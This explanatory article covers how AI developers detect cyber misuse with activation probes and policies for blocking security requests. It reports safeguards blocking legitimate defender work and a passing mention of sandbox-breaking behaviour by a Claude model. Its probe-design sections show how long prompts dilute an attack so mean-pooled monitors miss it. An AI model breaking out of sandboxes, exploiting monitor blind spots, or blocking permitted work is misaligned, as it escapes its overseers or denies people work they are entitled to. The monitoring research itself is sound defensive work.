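# Detecting Cyber Misuse of AI Models with Probes, and Using AI to Find and Patch Open-Source Vulnerabilities

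## What probes and AI bug-finding are

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can find security flaws in software. This helps both people who fix the flaws and attackers who use them to break into computers. In response, the companies that build the models monitor how customers use them, partly with probes, which are small detectors that read a model's internal state for signs of harmful use. The companies also use the models to look for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, so that the flaws get fixed before attackers find them.

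Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced both its new misuse probes and its AI bug-finding results on 5 February 2026, the day it released Claude Opus 4.6. Its launch announcement described six new cybersecurity probes for tracking different forms of misuse. A research post by Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at the company reported that the model had found more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source code. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), an Anthropic employee or an outside security researcher confirmed each one. The company had begun reporting the flaws and the first fixes were arriving, but most of the flaws still had to be fixed. The probes could detect misuse, but Anthropic said only that it might later block traffic in real time.

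### One small bug

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, keeps a public catalogue of the mistakes that make software insecure. One entry, *CWE-787*, covers programs that write data past the end of the memory set aside for it. In one of its examples, a function in the C programming language looks up a computer's name and copies it into a 64-byte block of memory called a buffer. The copying command doesn't check the name's length, so if the name is too long, the extra bytes overwrite whatever the program stores next to the buffer.

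The damage depends on what the extra bytes overwrite. The program may crash, or keep running and produce odd results. In the worst case, the extra bytes overwrite a return address, which records where the program should continue after the function finishes. An attacker who controls those bytes may be able to make the program run instructions they choose.

The missing length check is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use to make software do what it should not. An exploit is a working method or program that uses the flaw to cause harm or gain control. Here it would involve a network address that leads to an overlong name whose bytes are chosen to take over the program. A proof of concept is an input that only shows the flaw is real, often by crashing the program.

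A flaw is a zero-day as long as the people responsible for the software do not know about it. *Anthropic's newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities* (Nolan, 2026) uses the term for the flaws Claude found. *Zero-Day Attack*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines such an attack as one that exploits a previously unknown vulnerability.

A patch is a change to the code that removes the vulnerability. A patch for the hostname bug could change a single line, replacing the copying command with one that accepts a maximum length. MITRE rates that remedy as only moderately effective, because programmers also get lengths wrong. Its catalogue gives the example of a program that writes four numbers into a list with room for three. In an open-source project, the patch goes to a maintainer, who looks after the code and decides which changes to accept.

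Two of the bugs that Carlini and colleagues describe belong to this family. OpenSC, a tool for smart cards, joined several pieces of text without making sure the result would fit in its buffer. CGIF, a library for GIF images, was written on the assumption that compressed data is always smaller than the original. That is nearly always true, but Claude worked out how to build an image for which it is false. Maintainers have since patched both bugs.

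Security teams were automating the search for such bugs long before language models could help. Their main tool is the fuzzer, a program that feeds large amounts of random input to another program and checks for failures. Given enough time, a fuzzer would probably give the hostname function a name that is too long. A crash would then reveal the bug, but not every overflow causes a crash. C marks the end of each piece of text with an extra byte, so a name of exactly 64 characters needs 65 bytes, and writing one byte too many may do no visible damage.

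A sanitizer is a tool that checks a program's use of memory as the program runs and reports errors that might otherwise go unnoticed. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* manual describes a widely used one, which adds its checks when a programmer compiles the code (turns it into a runnable program). The program then stops at the first memory error and prints a report. The checks typically halve the program's speed, and the manual warns against building the tool into finished products. According to LLVM, the tool raises no false alarms, which matters a good deal when a language model is looking for bugs, since models sometimes report bugs that do not exist.

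Finding bugs with fuzzers and sanitizers was already largely automatic a decade ago. Google's *Announcing OSS-Fuzz* (2016) introduced a free service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects, at the time running about four trillion test cases a week. In the announcement's example, the service found a bug in font-handling code and notified the maintainer, who fixed it, and the service then confirmed the fix, all within a day. Opus 4.6 could also use fuzzers, but it read code and its change history as well, and it found serious flaws in projects that fuzzers had been testing for years.

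### Why open-source flaws spread

Programmers rarely write all of a product's code themselves. If a product must create GIF files, its programmers will usually include a library such as CGIF, along with any bugs it has. One flaw can therefore end up in many products whose owners have never looked at the library's code. Carlini and colleagues started with open source because it runs in everything from company systems to critical infrastructure. Fixes spread more slowly than the flaws did, because a patch to the library protects a product only after the product's owner installs the new version.

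Small teams or volunteers maintain many of these projects, with no security staff. A confirmed bug that arrives with a ready patch saves them work, but Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that reports of non-existent bugs have become a growing burden. People checked each of the 500 bugs, so that figure means more than a raw count of what a model flagged.

### What a probe reads

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it reads or writes, the model computes long lists of numbers called activations. These numbers encode information about the text so far, including much about its meaning. A request to steal passwords and a request to reset one share some words, but they tend to produce different patterns of activations.

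A classifier is a program that sorts its inputs into categories, as a spam filter sorts mail. A developer can look for misuse with a text classifier, a separate language model that reads the conversation and judges whether it is harmful. Its judgements can be good, but it is expensive to run. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every conversation with a second model of similar ability could double the cost of running the service.

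A probe is a classifier that takes the activations of a much larger model as its input. To build one, developers run many conversations through the model, each labeled harmful or harmless, and adjust the probe until its scores match the labels. Probes save computation because the model already computes its activations when it answers, so the developer only has to run the probe on them.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built at the company Reflection AI for its model Beam. The probe has about 350,000 adjustable numbers, while large language models have billions. With the probe on its own graphics processor and 64 people using the model at once, the model's output slowed by 0.6%. The probe gives a harm score after every token. In one example of a harmful request, the score starts near zero and climbs as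 the request unfolds. The alarm goes off at the first token whose score passes a set threshold, so a probe can raise the alarm while the model is still answering.

Such detectors are judged by their recall and their false-positive rate. Recall is the share of harmful cases that a detector catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Both are needed, because a detector that flags everything has perfect recall. Alfano and colleagues set their probe to flag at most 5% of a sample of harmless sessions and measured its recall. The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in test sessions, compared with 72.7% for a text classifier built on Kimi K3, a language model developed in China.

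A false-positive rate of 5% sounds small until one considers how rare attackers are. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one request in a thousand is harmful. A detector with 93% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would then raise more than 50 false alarms for each harmful request it caught. (Alfano and colleagues describe their harmless sessions as challenging, so the rate on everyday traffic may well be lower.)

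The rate also depends heavily on which harmless requests a tester picks. In the 2026 paper *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, probes of the simplest kind flagged between 29% and 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. A question about how to kill a frozen program is an example of such a prompt.

### Why a developer watches a model that already refuses

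Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but users find jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. Kramár and colleagues judge that current training methods are not robust enough to rely on. A monitor, such as a probe, gives an attacker a second obstacle. Combining defenses helps more if they fail in different cases. In the experiments of *Activation Monitoring*, the mistakes of probes showed no correlation with those of text classifiers, which suggests that a developer who uses both will miss less.

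Anthropic had also seen its models misused. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, which reports the model's test results, mentions criminals who had used the company's models in extortion attempts, and a spying campaign, partly automated with AI, that the company attributed to a state-sponsored group. The same document gives another reason for monitoring. Opus 4.6 scored close to 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and Anthropic concluded that its existing tests could no longer track how its models' skills were growing. When tests no longer give a useful warning before release, it becomes more important to observe how people use the model afterwards.

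Monitoring has become stricter since then. In June 2026, Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, with detectors that block requests during the conversation. SC Media reported that the first stage of screening examines the model's internal activations, and a classifier then makes the final decision on whatever that stage flags. Anthropic conceded in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that such classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content, and said it deliberately set them to block some requests that are probably harmless.

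### The same words from a defender and an attacker

A maintainer who wants to fix the hostname bug and an attacker who wants to exploit it both need to know which line copies the name without checking its length. Both could paste the code into a chatbot and type the same request. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI noted that "find vulnerabilities in my code" could be the start of responsible patching or of a break-in. Knowledge that is useful to both defenders and attackers is usually called dual use.

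The work becomes somewhat less ambiguous in its later stages. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark of 430 tasks from vulnerable software, divides each task into an analysis of the flaw, a proof of concept and an exploit, and treats each step as closer to practical use in an attack than the last. An explanation of the missing length check would help an attacker less than a finished exploit. But even a request for an exploit doesn't show that the user is an attacker, because professional testers also write exploits, with permission from the companies whose systems they attack. In a later post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic wrote that the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorization.

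A probe has no direct access to either fact, and the two requests are hard to tell apart even when they are not quite identical. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested probes on pairs of requests about the same topic, one harmful and one legitimate. The probes had been trained on broader examples, in which harmful and harmless requests were easy to tell apart. At the alarm threshold set using those examples, the probe for one model, Llama, blocked 69 of 70 legitimate requests. Moving the threshold does not fully solve this, because a harmful request may well score higher than the legitimate request it is paired with but lower than a legitimate request from another pair. Any single threshold will therefore block some legitimate requests or let some harmful ones through.

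These pairs were synthetic, and the probes had no training on such close cases, so 69 out of 70 is a poor estimate of how a purpose-built detector would perform. The probe that Alfano and colleagues trained on more than a million labelled passages does far better on its own test. It also follows a whole session, which may reveal more about the user's purpose than a single request can. It has much less evidence at the first request. If a maintainer and a thief open with the same words and the same code, the model computes the same activations for both, so the probe returns the same score.

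## Deciding which cybersecurity requests to block

A developer has to decide whether scanning a network or writing an exploit counts as harm before anyone can label the conversations that train a probe. The developer also has to write that decision down precisely enough for people or models to apply it to a very large number of cases. Anthropic published its rules for Claude Fable 5 in a post that also lists what the classifiers should allow. The hardest part of those rules concerns bug-finding, and Anthropic has since changed it.

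### Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from the most clearly dangerous to the most clearly harmless. The first category, prohibited uses, covers requests that help attackers far more than defenders, an imbalance the company calls an asymmetry. Examples include writing ransomware and sabotaging a power or water plant through its computers. The asymmetry is less clear for some prohibited uses. Defenders regularly practise evading antivirus software to see whether anyone notices, but Anthropic prohibits it because it can do great harm and often appears in real attacks.

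High-risk dual use covers much of the daily work of professional security testers. They imitate attacks by breaking into a client's systems with permission (penetration testing), moving from one compromised machine to the next, and writing exploits. Anthropic planned to block the whole category on Fable 5 until it could better limit access to people it knew to be legitimate. It planned the block more because it couldn't be sure who the user was than because it thought the work was wrong.

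Low-risk dual-use requests lean towards defence. They include requests to scan systems that are open to the public internet, test encryption protocols for research, and find vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests, but it still blocks a large fraction.

Benign use is work with little or no chance of abuse, such as debugging, fixing a known flaw, studying logs after a break-in, or taking malware apart to see how it works. If the classifiers block any of this, the block is probably a mistake.

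Some computer crime falls outside all four categories. These classifiers do not cover thefts from cryptocurrency wallets or scams that involve no malware, although separate classifiers handle some of these requests. A cyber detector with excellent recall may therefore miss a good deal of online crime because nobody trained it to detect those crimes.

### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately sets the blocking threshold for its classifiers below the line between low-risk and high-risk work, so that harmful requests that look slightly safer than they are still get blocked. The band between the threshold and that line is called the safety margin. It overlaps heavily with the low-risk category, and only requests that look very clearly safe get past it. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models.

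The resulting filter was broad. When the model came out, The Hacker News (2026) reported that the cyber classifier covered reconnaissance (gathering information about a target) as well as exploit development. Much reconnaissance consists of scanning public systems, which the written policy counts as low-risk.

Widening the margin catches more disguised attacks but also blocks more requests from defenders. A blocked request to Fable usually goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user often gets a weaker answer instead of none. The safeguards also affect people who do no security work. Anthropic offers the next version, Fable 5.1, to vetted users under the name Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) points to a footnote in Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1. It scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test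 of command-line work, because the cyber safeguards affected tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

The number of blocks may fall because a developer has narrowed the margin, because the classifier has become better at telling requests apart, or because the policy has changed. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic expected about 85% fewer interventions for Claude Opus 5 than for Fable 5, but the company had both loosened the classifiers and permitted more kinds of work. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider margin because the model was better at hacking, but still expected significantly fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had produced at launch.

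The trend continued with Fable 5.2 in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer cyber blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If that is right, the improvement came from sorting requests better, with little or no loss of safety.

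### Finding a bug and exploiting it

Under Fable 5's policy, Anthropic blocked the automatic generation of exploits but aimed to block bug-finding only when it was "high-uplift", meaning that other widely available models could not easily find the same vulnerability. It allowed other bug-finding on the grounds that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers, a view long held by security researchers and shared by the US government. But that argument doesn't cover attackers, who will keep the bugs they find secret.

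Anthropic's own tests give some support for treating finding vulnerabilities differently from exploiting them. In one, Anthropic gave its models, with safeguards off, about 830 entry points into open-source projects that Google's OSS-Fuzz service covers. The models had to find a vulnerability and then develop the beginnings of an exploit. Opus 5 produced at least a crash in 79.4% of attempts, and Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 for vetted users, did so in 80.0%. But Opus 5 redirected the program's execution, the top grade, only 4 times, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 17 for Mythos 5.1. The models were worse at exploiting vulnerabilities than at finding them, so blocking exploitation withholds more from an attacker than blocking finding would.

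Blocking requests achieves less when the bugs are easy. In June 2026, Anthropic reviewed a report about a technique that had led Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its least capable models at the time. The company called the episode a borderline case for its safeguards.

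The high-uplift rule is much harder to apply than the rule on exploits, because whether a bug counts depends on what other companies' models can do at the time. When a rival releases a better model, the same request can move from the high-risk category to the low-risk one.

Anthropic illustrates this moving baseline with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library that became public in December 2021. On the company's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks, a technique that got a model to find Log4Shell at that time would count as severe. Today it would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. A classifier may go on blocking searches for bugs that anyone can now find until the developer relabels the examples and retrains it.

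The classifier also has to estimate how hard a bug is to find before anyone has found it. When a user pastes in ten thousand lines of code and asks for memory errors, nobody yet knows which errors are there. Running other models on the same code can show whether they would find them too. Anthropic did this when it reviewed the June report, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. That review took about two weeks, but a classifier that blocks requests during a conversation has to decide almost immediately. It can use the kind of software or the way the user describes the task, but neither is a good guide to how well hidden a bug is.

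Even with a perfect classifier, the high-uplift rule would prevent a maintainer without special access from using Fable 5 to find the bugs that no other available model can find. Those bugs would then stay in the code until someone releases another model that can find them, perhaps with weaker safeguards.

### Source code and compiled programs

With Opus 5, Anthropic moved to a distinction that is easier to see, between source code and compiled programs. The new model has the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that it lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic made the same change for Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Both models still block searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, the form in which companies sell most commercial software.

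Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code for the software they defend, while someone who has only the compiled program is more likely to be an attacker. A classifier can generally distinguish source code from a compiled program, but it could not reliably estimate a bug's difficulty. The company accepts that the rule will block some innocent people, such as a hospital engineer who wants to check an old device whose manufacturer no longer exists. Taking malware apart is on the benign list even though it also starts from a compiled program, so the classifier still has to identify what the user is looking for.

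For open-source software, the distinction does almost nothing to separate attackers from defenders, since an attacker can download the source as easily as a maintainer can. Anthropic is in effect betting that defenders will make better use of the same search. The bet looks fairly safe for ordinary bugs, which Opus 5 and Mythos 5 found about equally often. It is riskier for the hardest bugs, because a test that counts any crash as a success could hide large differences in how well the models find them. According to Anthropic, as reported by Pogorelec, an unnamed security firm compared Mythos 5.2 with other leading models, and every other model missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. Those bugs would have counted as high-uplift under the original rule.

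Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity safeguards on Fable. Pogorelec names two high-risk tasks that are blocked on Fable 5.2, penetration testing and exploit generation. Searching source code is not among them, which suggests that Fable 5.2 still allows it. If so, anyone can now ask for the kind of search that Anthropic tried to withhold from the public in June.

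### Judging dual-use work by its purpose

Reflection AI used a different rule to prepare training data for its Beam probe. Alfano and colleagues sorted hacking techniques from two public catalogues, MITRE ATT&CK and HackTricks, into three groups. They treated purely defensive work, such as developing a patch, as always harmless, and purely offensive work, such as releasing a worm (malware that spreads by itself), as always harmful. They treated dual-use work, such as penetration testing or scanning a network, as harmful only when its purpose was offensive or malicious.

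A penetration test done with the client's permission therefore counts as harmless under Reflection's rule, while Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block it. The companies also classify some acts differently. For example, Reflection treats stealing passwords and other credentials as purely offensive, while Anthropic lists it as high-risk dual use, presumably because penetration testers do it too. The category makes no difference to an ordinary Fable user, but it matters once a company relaxes its high-risk rules for people it has vetted.

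Reflection's rule comes closer to separating security testers from attackers, but it requires someone to infer a request's purpose from the text. Alfano and colleagues used a language model for this. The model divided each conversation into passages and worked through a fixed set of policy questions about each one, taking into account what came before. When an answer was uncertain, the model worked through more specific questions or followed both possible answers. A passage received a label only if every remaining path led to the same verdict.

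This procedure keeps doubtful labels out of the training data. But the researchers also left the unlabelled passages out of their tests, so the 93.1% recall reported earlier applies only to passages that the labelling model classified. They did not measure how the probe scores the most ambiguous requests, which are the hardest to set a policy for.

### One request in several contexts

The table shows how Anthropic's published policies would treat the request "check this code for memory errors", depending on what the user sends with it. The cases are illustrations, and the safety margin could still lead to blocking a request that the policy allows.

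| What the user sends with the request | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The source code of an open-source library | Allow, if other models could find the same bugs | Allow |
| The source code and a note that one line copies a name without checking its length, with a request to fix it | Allow | Allow |
| A compiled program without its source code | Block | Block |
| The source code and a request for a working exploit | Block | Block |
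| The source code, a request to break into a server that runs it, and a statement that the owner has agreed | Block | Block |

Anthropic's policy treats a maintainer and a thief alike if both send the first version. Under Reflection's rule, the two requests should get different labels, but nothing in the text shows which sender is which. Honest users seldom mention authorisation when they ask for help with their own code, because they have little reason to.

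When users do mention permission, as in the last row, a dishonest user can type the same sentence, and models can be too trusting of such statements. In pre-release tests, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation that it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. Fable's policy avoids the problem by blocking the break-in whatever the user says about permission, which means it also blocks testers who have a signed contract.

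Seeing more of a conversation sometimes helps in deciding whether to block a request. In one artificial session from the tests by Alfano and colleagues, a user says they are resuming the shutdown of a billing system and asks for a list of what they are about to wipe. The probe does not flag this message. A few steps later, the user asks the model to overwrite the billing records with random data so that nobody can recover them, and the probe flags the request. A text classifier built on Kimi K3 flags neither message. Flagging the second message was correct according to the labels, but an administrator legitimately retiring an old system might write something very similar. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing whether the company ordered the deletion, which cannot be determined from the conversation.

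A developer can also limit what the model outputs instead of trying to judge who is asking. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that the risk is much lower when users receive only a patch or a security alert and can't steer the model. Anthropic's Claude Security product, for example, scans a customer's code with Mythos and suggests patches. Business customers can use it without the vetting that direct access to Mythos requires. Anthropic acknowledges that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a patch, so an attacker could still submit an open-source library and study the patch that comes back.

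## Building a probe from a model's activations

Once a developer has a policy and a set of conversations labelled under it, training a probe is mostly arithmetic. The difficult parts are combining the evidence from thousands of tokens into one score, and choosing examples that teach the probe to recognise harm rather than the topic of hacking. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind published formulas for several designs they tried on the Gemini 2.5 Flash model. Alfano and colleagues chose a different design for Reflection's probe, the Iris Cyber Probe (Iris).

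### From activations to a harm score

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates the list of numbers attached to every token. A token therefore has different activations at different depths, and the developer has to choose where to read them. Kramár and colleagues read the layer halfway up. Iris reads the input to Beam's block 26, counting from zero. Alfano and colleagues tried blocks 23, 26 and 30 for the designs they compared with Iris, and found that 26 worked best for some and 30 for others. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that simple probes stayed accurate up to the last layer. The exact depth therefore seems to matter fairly little.

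The developer then runs every training conversation through the model, including any the model didn't write, and collects the activations. Other models produced some of Iris's training conversations, but the researchers ran all of them through Beam because the probe will read Beam's activations when it is in use.

The activations from a single layer are small enough to save to disk, so developers can train many candidate probes without running the large model again. Beam has 5,120 numbers per token at each layer, so at two bytes per number, one layer's activations for the 2.1 billion tokens in Iris's training set would still fill about 22 terabytes. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses probes that read every layer, which would multiply the storage by the number of layers. Kramár and colleagues think this is why the paper recommends computing the activations during training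 rather than storing them.

The simplest design is the linear probe. It multiplies each of a token's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results. If $x_t$ is the list of activations for token $t$ and $w$ is the list of weights, the token's score is

$$s_t = w \cdot x_t$$

A positive score is evidence of harm and a negative score is evidence against it. A mean-pooled linear probe averages the scores over all $n$ tokens in the prompt:

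$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} w \cdot x_t$$

The logistic function, written $\sigma$, then converts the result to a harm score between 0 and 1, after the probe adds a learned constant $b$:

$$p = \sigma(S + b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S+b)}}$$

A total of 0 becomes 0.5, a total of 2.5 becomes 0.92, and a total of −1 becomes 0.27. These values depend on the training data, which contains a much higher share of attacks than real traffic does, so they can't be read directly as the probability of an attack in real traffic.

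Training compares $p$ with the label $y$, which is 1 for a harmful example and 0 for a harmless one. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy:

$$\ell = -y\log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

A harmful example with a score of 0.92 adds 0.08 to the total error, while one with a score of 0.27 adds 1.31. An optimiser repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the average error. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe for 1,000 steps, using the whole training set at each step. They repeated the training from 100 random starting points and kept the probe that did best on separate validation data. Choosing their best design over the mean-pooled linear probe helped more than 13 times as much as picking a good starting point typically did.

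Building a probe doesn't require training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected individual neurons in open models based on which passages activated them. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### How a long prompt hides an attack

Averaging works badly when the harmful part of a prompt is short and the rest is long. Suppose that ten tokens score 6, all the others score −1, the constant $b$ is 0, and the probe flags a prompt when the mean plus $b$ is above 0. In a 20-token prompt, the mean is 2.5, so the probe flags it. In a 10,000-token prompt, the same ten tokens raise the mean to only about −0.99, so the probe misses the attack. It would miss the attack in any prompt of 70 tokens or more. Programmers routinely attach whole codebases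 to their requests, so an attacker could evade this probe without trying to.

Cunningham and colleagues dealt with the problem by replacing the average with an exponential moving average. They trained the probe in the same way, but when using it they kept a running value $m_t$ that gives the newest token a weight of $\alpha$:

$$m_t = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha)\,m_{t-1}, \qquad m_0 = 0, \qquad S = \max_t m_t$$

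They set $\alpha$ to 0.5, so a token's influence halves with each new token that follows. In the example, the ten harmful tokens push the running value to almost 6, however long the prompt is. But one stray token that scores 4 in a harmless prompt can push the running value from −1 to 1.5, which sets off a false alarm.

The formula above follows Kramár and colleagues, who average the raw scores. Cunningham and colleagues first apply the logistic function to each token's score, which limits the effect of extreme scores by capping each one at 1. The stray token would still raise the alarm, with a value of about 0.63 against a threshold of 0.5.

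An attention probe learns which tokens deserve the most weight. In the Gemini version, a small neural network first converts each token's activations into a shorter list, $y_t$. The probe then has several heads, each with two learned lists of numbers. The query $q_h$ determines how much a token counts, and the value $v_h$ determines its score. The probe computes a weighted average for each head and adds up the results:

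$$S = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\sum_{t} e^{\,q_h \cdot y_t}\,(v_h \cdot y_t)}{\sum_{t} e^{\,q_h \cdot y_t}}$$

This slows the dilution but doesn't stop it. Suppose a probe with one head has learned to give each harmful token 20 times the weight of a harmless one. The weighted average is about 5.7 in the 20-token prompt but about −0.86 in the 10,000-token prompt, so the probe still misses the attack in the longer prompt. To catch it, the probe would have to give harmful tokens more than 166 times the weight of harmless ones. In a million-token prompt, the ratio would have to exceed 16,000. Training a probe only on short prompts doesn't push it toward such extreme weights.

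Kramár and colleagues therefore tried a design called MultiMax, in which each head uses only its highest-scoring token:

$$S = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_{t}\,(v_h \cdot y_t)$$

With one head, the example attack now scores 6 at any length. But the stray harmless token scores 4, which also sets off the alarm, and longer prompts contain more tokens that could do this. If one harmless token in a million scored high enough, and such tokens were scattered at random, a 10,000-token prompt would have about a 1% chance of a false alarm, and a 900,000-token prompt would have about a 59% chance.

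The design that they selected for further experiments takes the maximum of rolling means. It averages each run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average. In the example, the attack still scores 6, but the stray token shares its window with nine tokens that score −1, so the average is only −0.5 and the alarm stays silent. The full version also weights the tokens within each window by attention:

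$$S = \max_{t} \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j s_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}, \qquad a_j = e^{\,q \cdot y_j}, \qquad s_j = v \cdot y_j$$

This formula is for one head, and the probe uses ten by default. The weighting reduces the protection against stray tokens. In the example, a stray token with more than 2.25 times the weight of its neighbours would again set off the alarm. Each token's activations contain information about the text before it, so a ten-token window also captures some information from earlier text.

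### Results on prompts of nearly a million tokens

To test these designs, Kramár and colleagues placed harmful requests before, after or between large collections of open-source code. They built harmless prompts similarly from ordinary coding requests, and these averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Except for the probe in the last row of the table, they trained the probes only on short prompts. They also used short prompts to set the alarm thresholds.

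| Probe | Harmful long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-pooled linear | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear with moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Maximum of rolling means (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The mean-pooled probe missed almost all the attacks, as expected from the arithmetic. It was not a particularly strong linear probe, because the researchers had tuned their training settings for larger designs. But the moving-average probe was trained the same way and missed fewer than 2% of the attacks, so mean pooling must be the main cause of the misses. However, the moving-average probe flagged more than an eighth of the harmless long prompts.

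The paper describes attention probes as prone to false alarms on long prompts, but its own figures show the opposite for the plain attention probe, which flagged none of the harmless prompts and missed 88% of the attacks. MultiMax caught nearly every attack, but its false alarms ranged from a manageable number to 82% of harmless prompts, a rate that would make even a probe with perfect recall useless.

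The selected probe had the best balance among the designs in the table that trained on short prompts. Its exact miss rate is uncertain because the test included at most 436 long attacks, so a 3% miss rate represents no more than 13 prompts. The researchers had excluded 1,711 of their 2,147 long attacks because the underlying requests also appeared in the training data. The miss rate also depends on the threshold. With a threshold that put more weight on avoiding false alarms, the same design missed 10% of the attacks and flagged 0.4% of the harmless prompts.

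Training on long prompts also solved the problem, and it produced an attention probe that did slightly better than the selected one. But that probe cost 22 times as much to train, because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory and had to be moved in and out during training. For a model with as many activations per token as Beam, one layer's activations for a single million-token prompt take up about 10 gigabytes. The extra cost would be a particular problem for a developer who wants to try hundreds of designs.

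Kramár and colleagues tried about 2,500 designs using Google's AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. The search started from an attention probe and arrived at designs that also take the maximum over tokens. The final design missed 4.8% of the long attacks and flagged 1.7% of the harmless long prompts. This test is less independent than the others because the search had used some long prompts to score its candidates.

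### Iris and its memory

Iris uses a recurrent network, which keeps a summary of the conversation and updates it at every token. It first rescales the 5,120 activations and compresses them into 64 features, $z_t$. This step accounts for most of the probe's 349,697 adjustable numbers, since 5,120 times 64 is already 327,680. The features then go into a minGRU, a compact recurrent unit that Feng and colleagues introduced in 2024. Its memory, $u_t$, is a list of 128 numbers that starts at zero for each conversation. In its simplest form, the update is

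$$g_t = \sigma(W_g z_t + b_g), \qquad c_t = W_c z_t + b_c$$

$$u_t = (1 - g_t)\,u_{t-1} + g_t\,c_t, \qquad p_t = \sigma(w \cdot u_t + b)$$

Here $c_t$ is the new information from the current token, and the gate $g_t$ determines how much of the old memory it replaces. Each of the 128 numbers has its own gate. The last formula converts the memory into a harm score.

The gates depend on the current token. If they were all fixed at 0.5, the memory would be a set of moving averages like the one described earlier. A gate near 0 lets the probe retain evidence for a long time. If a gate stays at 0.001, about 37% of what was in memory remains after a thousand tokens. A gate near 1 replaces the old evidence almost at once, which would let the score fall quickly when the model refuses a request.

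An attention probe can also run one token at a time. Kramár and colleagues show that it needs to store only two numbers per head, the current average and the total weight so far. Each new token moves the average towards its own value by a fraction equal to its share of the total weight. An ordinary token's share shrinks as the conversation grows, and may be about 1/10,000 by the ten-thousandth token. A minGRU's gates have no such built-in decline, so new evidence can have as much effect late in a conversation as at the start.

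In the tests by Alfano and colleagues, this kind of memory helped the probe find the harmful part of a conversation. On their main measure, which covers only false-positive rates below 10%, chance scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Iris scored 0.884, against 0.835 for a probe without memory and 0.786 for a simple attention probe. Three other designs with more elaborate forms of attention or memory scored between 0.871 and 0.878, so the minGRU's advantage over them was small. The researchers did not test the rolling-mean design selected for Gemini, and the conversations in this comparison were no longer than about 221,000 tokens, far shorter than the Gemini test prompts. A separate test of Iris included sessions of up to 1.02 million tokens, but those were all harmless. The published results therefore don't show whether Iris or the Gemini probe is better.

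According to Alfano and colleagues, OpenAI described another combination, an attention probe with decay, in November 2026. The decay presumably gives older tokens less weight.

### Attacks and harmless lookalikes

A probe learns whatever best separates its harmful examples from its harmless ones. If all the harmful examples are about hacking and all the harmless ones are about cooking, it can do very well in training just by detecting the topic, but it would then regularly flag security professionals for their ordinary work.

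Developers guard against this with hard negatives, which are harmless requests that look like attacks. Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity experts select and label the short attacks and the short hard negatives. One hard negative asks how the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax exploited a flaw in the Apache Struts software. Others come from people reviewing their own code or studying on security training platforms. The team also generated longer conversations that start like a gradual attack but never become harmful.

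The training set was small. The published breakdown lists 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary harmless requests and 41 attacks spread over several turns. The training also included hard negatives, but the breakdown doesn't list them separately. The selected probe missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks, which is not very surprising given that the training set had only 41 of them.

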